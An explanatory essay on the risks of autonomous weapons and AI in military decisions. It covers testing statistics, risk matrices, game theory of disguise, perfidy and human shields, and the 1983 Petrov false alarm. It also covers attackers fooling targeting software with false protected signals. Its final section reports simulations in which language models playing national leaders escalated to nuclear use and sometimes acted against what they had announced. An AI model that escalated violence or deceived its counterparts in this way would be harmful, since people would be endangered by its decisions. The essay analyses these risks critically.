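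The 95 per cent guarantee of conformal prediction does not apply separately to the contacts at which the weapon fires. Among 1,000 contacts, 50 of the sets of possible labels may leave out the true one. If the weapon fires at the 200 contacts whose sets contain only the label "tank", and all 50 errors are among them, a quarter of its shots will be false engagements. Conformal prediction is therefore most useful as a reason to hold fire. The guarantee also no longer holds if the weapon is moved to a different kind of war, and the software gives no warning of this.

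### Limits on area and time

Commanders can also limit the harm a wrong probability does. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for 24 hours. If it meets five harmless vehicles an hour and attacks 1 per cent of them, it will make 1.2 false engagements on average. Searching the same area for only two hours would reduce that to 0.1. On a shorter mission in a smaller area, the weather and traffic are also more likely to resemble what the commander expected at launch.

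Scharre analyses the same limits through *damage potential*, the harm a system could do from when it starts to fail until a person corrects it or it stops. In a US Navy test that Hehir describes, a drone escaped human control for only three minutes but caused a tugboat to capsize. Scharre warns that an autonomous weapon that begins to misidentify targets may go on attacking until it runs out of ammunition. A limit on ammunition works even when the software's probabilities are worthless, because a drone with four missiles can make at most four false engagements with them. But it also limits how many real targets the drone can destroy.

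### How much testing is enough

Suppose a government wants 95 per cent confidence that a weapon attacks fewer than one harmless contact in 10,000. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Testers need that chance to be below 5 per cent when e is one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 trials. If one error occurs, they need about 47,000. At ten minutes per trial, 30,000 trials would take 208 days of testing around the clock.

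Making the trials independent is harder than running enough of them. Thirty thousand pictures of the same 30 buses are closer to 30 independent trials than to 30,000, and 30 trials without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 10 per cent. If the government wants the assurance of 30,000 independent trials for each of 20 combinations of weather and terrain, it needs 600,000. Strictly, the testers must start again after every software update, and a weapon that learns after launch is never quite the one they tested. Computer simulations can run enough trials cheaply, but the results then depend on how well the programmers have anticipated battlefield conditions. Scharre expects testing to reduce the risk without eliminating it, because a complex system can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can test.

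An error rate of one in 10,000 may still be too high. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would result in about four shootdowns, twice as many as Patriot had in 2003. Testing on this scale can reveal that a weapon is clearly unfit, and can support a narrow claim, such as that it seldom mistakes a bus for a tank in dry weather. It is much less able to prove that a weapon is safe to use when many friendly aircraft are flying.

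### Losses that no test can measure

Even if the system's probabilities were perfect, someone would still have to choose the loss ratio, because no test can show how many escaped tanks are as bad as hitting a bus full of children. If one official sets the ratio at 20 and another sets it at 100, the firing threshold is 95.2 per cent for the first and 99 per cent for the second. If both accept that a contact is 97 per cent likely to be a tank, the first would fire and the second would hold fire.

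Averaging the officials' views gives a different threshold depending on which error is used as the unit, so someone has to choose a ratio and defend it. If a missed tank counts as 1, hitting the bus counts as 20 or 100. With equal weights, the average is 60 and the threshold is 98.4 per cent. If hitting the bus counts as 1 instead, a missed tank counts as 0.05 or 0.01, the average is 0.03 and the threshold is 97.1 per cent. At 98 per cent, the weapon would hold fire under the first threshold and fire under the second, even though the officials' opinions haven't changed.

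### Risk matrices

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, propose that governments jointly assess these weapons, using a framework adapted from the UN's climate panel. Assessors consider the hazard (such as the weapon's payload and range), who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. They then place each possible harm in a *risk matrix*, which combines its severity with its likelihood.

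| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Major** | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| **Serious** | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| **Moderate** | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| **Light** | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| **Minimal** | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

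The matrix makes assessors write down what they think could go wrong, and it doesn't require more precision than they have. But its bands are far too wide for weapons. A 19 per cent chance of major harm gets the same "low" rating as a one-in-a-million chance, and a 19 per cent chance of serious harm counts as negligible.

The rating also depends on what the assessors count as one event. If a weapon has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous false engagement each time it fires, the risk per shot is rated low. Over 161 shots, the chance of at least one disaster passes 80 per cent, and the risk is rated extreme. Blanchard and colleagues present the matrix as a first version and mention continuous scales as an alternative. Continuous scales would remove the jumps between bands, but assessors would still have to decide whether to rate each shot or the whole campaign.

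Their most useful addition is to have assessors grade the evidence behind each probability as strong, medium or weak, which works only if someone checks details such as the age of images. Assessors may then treat a low probability based on weak evidence like a higher one based on strong evidence. An official who put the chance of error at Minab below 20 per cent, but knew that the images were seven years old, could have moved the strike one column to the right, from low to high risk.

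Even an accurate rating does not determine whether a government should accept the risk. To decide that, Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. It multiplies how far a weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, by the value of that principle. It also multiplies the weapon's importance to a competing interest, such as national security, by the value of that interest, and then divides the first product by the second. A higher result favours protecting the principle. If the interference scores 4, the weapon's importance to security scores 2, and the two values are equal, the result is 2. If the government instead values security four times as highly as distinction, the same scores give 0.5.

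Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers on these values, since any they chose might seem arbitrary. They want armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to settle them in a legitimate international forum, but admit that it is hard to say whose tolerance for risk should count. A country that expects to use such weapons and one that expects to be attacked with them would probably give very different answers.

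## How an adversary changes the calculation

So far the base rate has depended on things like how many buses use a road. But attackers can examine wreckage or send a cheap drone to find out what a weapon fires at, and then change how they look. The firing threshold then affects the probability it is compared with. In game theory, such a threshold is a *strategy*, a rule for acting against an opponent who is also choosing.

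### The mimicry game

Suppose 100 civilian cars and 50 attackers use the road past a base each month. The attackers can travel in military vehicles or in cars that look civilian. The defender always fires at military vehicles and has to decide whether to fire at civilian-looking cars too. Every shot destroys its target. Destroying a civilian car counts as a loss of 4, and letting an attacker through counts as a loss of 1. The table shows the defender's losses.

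| | Attackers use military vehicles | Attackers use civilian-looking cars |
|---|---|---|
| **Spare civilian-looking cars** | 0 | 50 |
| **Fire at civilian-looking cars** | 400 | 400 |

Sparing the cars is better for the defender whatever the attackers do. The attackers can work this out, so all 50 drive civilian-looking cars and get through. A camera that perfectly distinguishes army trucks from family cars no longer helps, because a third of the family cars now carry attackers.

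At a loss ratio of 4 the firing threshold is 80 per cent, so firing at these cars is worthwhile only if there are more than 400 attackers per 100 civilians. A commander with 600 attackers could disguise 400 of them and hold back the rest. The number of attackers who can hide among 100 civilians rises as the defender places more value on civilian lives, reaching 2,000 at a loss ratio of 20.

The defender can do better by adding a third option, which is to stop and search cars. Suppose a checkpoint does this to every civilian-looking car, at a burden of 0.1 per car, and finds 80 per cent of the disguised attackers. The loss is then 15 for the stops and 10 for the attackers who get through, or 25 in total, half of what it was. Guards at a gate have this option, but a drone doesn't because it can't search a car.

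### The ban on perfidy

If enough attackers travelled in ambulances, soldiers would start firing at ambulances, and the wounded would lose their protection. A unit that has lost friends to a fake ambulance may also care less about hitting a real one. If it used to consider hitting a real ambulance four times as bad as letting an attacker through, and now considers them equally bad, it will fire once attackers outnumber genuine crews.

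The law tries to prevent this by banning *perfidy*. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing enemies by inviting their trust in a legal protection with the intent to betray it. Standard examples are pretending to surrender and misusing the red cross emblem. Camouflage and decoys are lawful because they deceive the enemy without abusing a protection that others need.

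The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by the legal scholars White, Kwik and Velenczei, describes how this could work between machines. A surveillance system detects a convoy at dusk. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system recommends holding fire, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts. Minutes later the vehicles, which are uncrewed, launch loitering munitions that kill the defenders.

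Article 37's ban covers deception that leads an adversary "to believe" that someone is protected, but software has no beliefs. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that the ban should still apply if the false signal made the system hold fire and the deceivers intended to exploit that. Otherwise the law would create what they call a compliance paradox, in which the more reliably a weapon holds fire when it detects protected signals, the easier it is to attack. Armies would then have a reason to build weapons that ignore those signals. Their reading fits the purpose of the ban, though no court appears to have tested it.

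Automation makes such deception easier to repeat, because a trick that fools one weapon will probably fool every copy. It can also make deception harder to prove. An attacker might transmit a signal that sounds like random noise but leads the enemy's software to classify a convoy as medical, then claim that its own system learned to send the signal without anyone intending it. Scharre warns that an enemy could manipulate large numbers of autonomous weapons into attacking their own side.

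A ban deters only those who expect to suffer for breaking it. Georgetown Law's *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) sets out Corn's view that fighters' incentive to distinguish themselves from civilians is too weak to protect civilians by itself. His proposal to punish attempts would help because Article 37 covers perfidy only when someone is killed, injured or captured. If only three in ten disguised attacks harm anyone, a rule that also covered attempts would apply to more than three times as many attacks.

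Conventional armies fighting groups that hide among civilians may want looser rules so they can use disguises too. FPRI's *Fighting Irregular Wars* (2025) accepts that such armies face tactical dilemmas, but warns that relaxing the ban could endanger protected people. In the mimicry game, if the second side also used civilian cars, both sides would have more reason to fire at such cars.

### Human shields

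A fighter who uses *human shields* puts civilians near a military target, or moves the target near them, to discourage an attack or make it disproportionate. Additional Protocol I forbids the practice, but under Article 51(8) one side's violation does not release the other from its duties towards civilians.

A fixed limit on civilian harm is easy to exploit, and it gives an enemy who learns of it a reason to endanger the civilians it is meant to protect. If a weapon may kill no more than two civilians to destroy a tank, the enemy can park every tank beside a house where three people live.

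The political scientist Humphreys (2026), in *Human shields*, a set of slides on work in progress, models this choice. Rebels decide what share of their fighters, r, will mix with civilians. The state decides how much force to use in populated areas. Let θ be the weight the state gives to civilian harm and k a measure of how well its attacks find the hidden fighters. The state attacks only if

**r > θ/k**

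If θ is 0.3 and k is 0.6, the state attacks once more than half the fighters are hiding among civilians. Rebels who know this hide exactly half their fighters, and the state never attacks. If better sensors raise k to 0.9, only a third can hide without triggering an attack. If k stays at 0.6 and the state doubles the weight it gives to civilians, all of them can hide without triggering one.

In this simple version of the model, civilians die only when the rebels don't know how much the state cares about civilians. The rebels have to guess, and the state attacks if it cares less than they expected. Keeping a limit secret stops an enemy from parking tanks just beyond it, but also makes a fatal misjudgement more likely. Humphreys adds that fighters may hide among civilians partly to make the state reveal how little it values civilian lives, in which case an attack would serve their purpose.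 He also notes that attacks can occur even with full information if the state's costs rise in a different way.

Some people would solve the problem by giving less weight to the lives of human shields. In the simple version of the problem, this would reduce hiding among civilians if the rebels knew about it. If the rebels are uncertain, Humphreys expects that giving less weight to civilian deaths would lead to more violence. The people killed would often be residents who had no say in where a fighter parked a tank.

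### Two sides that each fear attack

A war can also start when neither side wants one. One side might strike because it fears the other will, and the other might strike because it knows about that fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether this could lead two rational opponents into war, and called the compounding of fears a "multiplier" effect. The next table illustrates it with invented losses, giving side A's loss first.

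| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 100, 20 |
| **A strikes** | 20, 100 | 60, 60 |

Suppose two adversaries, A and B, must each decide whether to strike or wait. Each side loses nothing if both wait, 20 if it strikes alone, 60 if both strike, and 100 if it waits while the other strikes. If A thinks there is a probability p that B will strike, A's expected loss is 100p from waiting and 20(1 − p) + 60p from striking. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when p exceeds one-third. If each side expects the other to strike, both will, even though neither would lose anything if both waited.

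Fear of attack can grow from a small start. Suppose A thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that B's government is reckless enough to strike whatever happens, a 10 per cent chance that it is nervous enough to strike if it sees more than a 10 per cent risk of attack, and another 10 per cent chance that it would strike if it saw more than a 20 per cent risk. B thinks the same of A. The 15 per cent risk is enough to make the more nervous type strike, which raises the risk to 25 per cent. That makes the less nervous type strike too, which raises the risk to 35 per cent, and now even an ordinary government would strike first. If the chance of a reckless government were 9 per cent, neither nervous type would strike, and the risk would stay at 9 per cent.

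Faster weapons make waiting more dangerous, because a surprise attack can destroy more before the victim responds. If the loss from being struck first rises from 100 to 140, the probability of an attack that justifies striking first falls from 33 to 20 per cent. In the example, ordinary governments would then strike one step earlier. Missiles on submarines have the opposite effect, because the victim can still retaliate. If they raise the loss from striking first to 80 and the loss when both strike to 90, while the loss from being struck first stays at 100, a government should wait unless it is at least 89 per cent sure of an attack.

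Automated retaliation may deter an attack because nobody can lose their nerve at the last moment. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggests automation can make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. But automation also removes the person who might notice a false alarm.

### When automated forces react to each other

Autonomous weapons on a border could create a smaller version of this problem. Suppose each side's weapons return fire automatically, and each shot provokes an average of 0.5 shots in reply. One mistaken shot leads to about two shots in total, counting the first. If each shot provokes 0.9 replies, the total is about ten. If each provokes one or more, the expected total keeps growing until the weapons run out of ammunition or someone switches them off.

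Every weapon in that exchange might be working as its designers intended. Testing one side's weapons alone would not reveal the danger, because the number of replies depends on both sides' settings, which armies rarely share with their enemies. Scharre lists unintended escalation in a crisis as one possible result of an accident with autonomous weapons. A cap on automatic replies would help. If each weapon may return fire only twice before an officer has to approve more, the exchange will pause even if both sides have set their weapons to respond to everything.

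A cap is harder to accept when the second reply might come too late, such as against incoming missiles. Schelling described the same trade-off between errors for nuclear warning systems in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and start a war. When two countries fear each other, one country's response to a seagull can look to the other like the start of an attack.

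### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, when it reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts, and relations with the United States were tense. Petrov's orders were to pass a warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, but he judged this one a false alarm. Investigators later traced the fault to a satellite.

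Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons. He expected a real American attack to be a barrage large enough to cripple the country. He also doubted the satellite technology, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual in the minutes that followed.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests how much these reasons mattered:

1. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was one in 10,000, and Oko gave a false warning one night in 1,000. After a warning, the odds against a real attack were ten to one, so its probability was about 9 per cent.
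2. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly all false warnings would involve only a few, the odds against an attack rise to 1,000 to one.
3. If ground radar would have detected real missiles 95 per cent of the time, its silence raises the odds to about 20,000 to one.

Another reason to wait was that the Soviet Union could retaliate later. Launching could not have stopped missiles already in flight, so the loss from waiting was only the difference between retaliating at once and retaliating after they landed. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal. If a mistaken launch counts as a loss of 100 and delayed retaliation as a loss of 1, the threshold for launching is 99 per cent. If the missiles might have killed the leadership and paralysed the response, the loss from delay could be 50, but the threshold would still be 67 per cent, far above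 the 9 per cent in the first step.

Captain Rogers on the Vincennes was in a worse position than Petrov, because his ship might not have survived to respond if he had waited. Waiting is also a problem for an interceptor guarding a town, since firing after the missile lands saves nobody. Petrov's example therefore supports restraint in nuclear retaliation much more than in missile defence.

How close the world came to war is uncertain. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have shared his doubts. But software that followed the orders he had been given would have passed on the warning. Engineers could have programmed it to discount any warning of fewer than 50 missiles, but an enemy who discovered that rule could have attacked with 49.

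### Crisis simulations with language models

To study how AI would behave in such crises, researchers have had language models play national leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues ran five models in three scenarios with eight simulated nations, according to a blog post by skyresearch, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*. Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, reports that several of the models tended to escalate. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in an imagined US-China conflict and found the models significantly more aggressive.

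In Payne's own tournament, three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

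At least one side launched a tactical nuclear strike (a limited strike on a military target) in 95 per cent of games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning. Both sides also made nuclear threats in 95 per cent of games, and King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for these threats. The table gives the results for each model's 14 appearances as a leader, counting a game against itself as two appearances.

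| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding ground. Nuclear threats rarely worked, as opponents reduced their level of force only a quarter of the time after a nuclear action.

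GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. Its opponents learned to exploit its restraint, much as attackers exploit a defender who always spares cars that look civilian. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through on its threats, shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

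Some of the aggression probably came from the rules. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until someone had used a tactical weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. The models had no access to the scores for each action, but they did have access to the resulting changes in territory. The prompt for one scenario also described the enemy as about to launch and included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In terms of Schelling's problem, this sets the probability of attack close to one, so a model that struck first was following the prompt's implied advice.

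Payne also included accidents, which replaced a chosen nuclear-level action with a more violent one 5 to 15 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, a model that takes ten such actions has a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents only increased the violence and caused two of the three cases of all-out war. Both involved GPT-5.2, which had chosen something less extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war, so the 14 per cent in the table reflects bad luck more than GPT-5.2's intentions.

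The tournament had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have been more careful under the same rules. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide data on language models and very little on how people behave in a crisis. They suggest that the models escalate partly because their training texts contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also tend to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons in public than they are in private, and models learn mostly from the public statements.

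A later experiment in War on the Rocks supports a different explanation. Its models found ways out of the crisis in the first two rounds, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third round, the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. If training texts were the whole explanation, the first two rounds should have gone badly too. The goal, which whoever deploys a system chooses, seems to have mattered a great deal.

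These simulations are weak evidence about the autonomous weapons now in service. An interceptor system compares an object's speed and path with stored settings and does not factor in reputation or alliance politics. Payne's 95 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often such a weapon would fire by mistake. Newer versions have also replaced all three of his models.

The results matter more for decision-support systems. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that human strategists already use such models for advice. In Drinkall's simulated air war, the models also chose more harmful targets as the fighting went on. An army that buys such a system should test it with different goals, with and without deadlines, and against opponents who learn from its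 behaviour. A test without deadlines would have shown that GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons, and an officer who relied on that result could be misled when asking for its advice with ten minutes left to decide.
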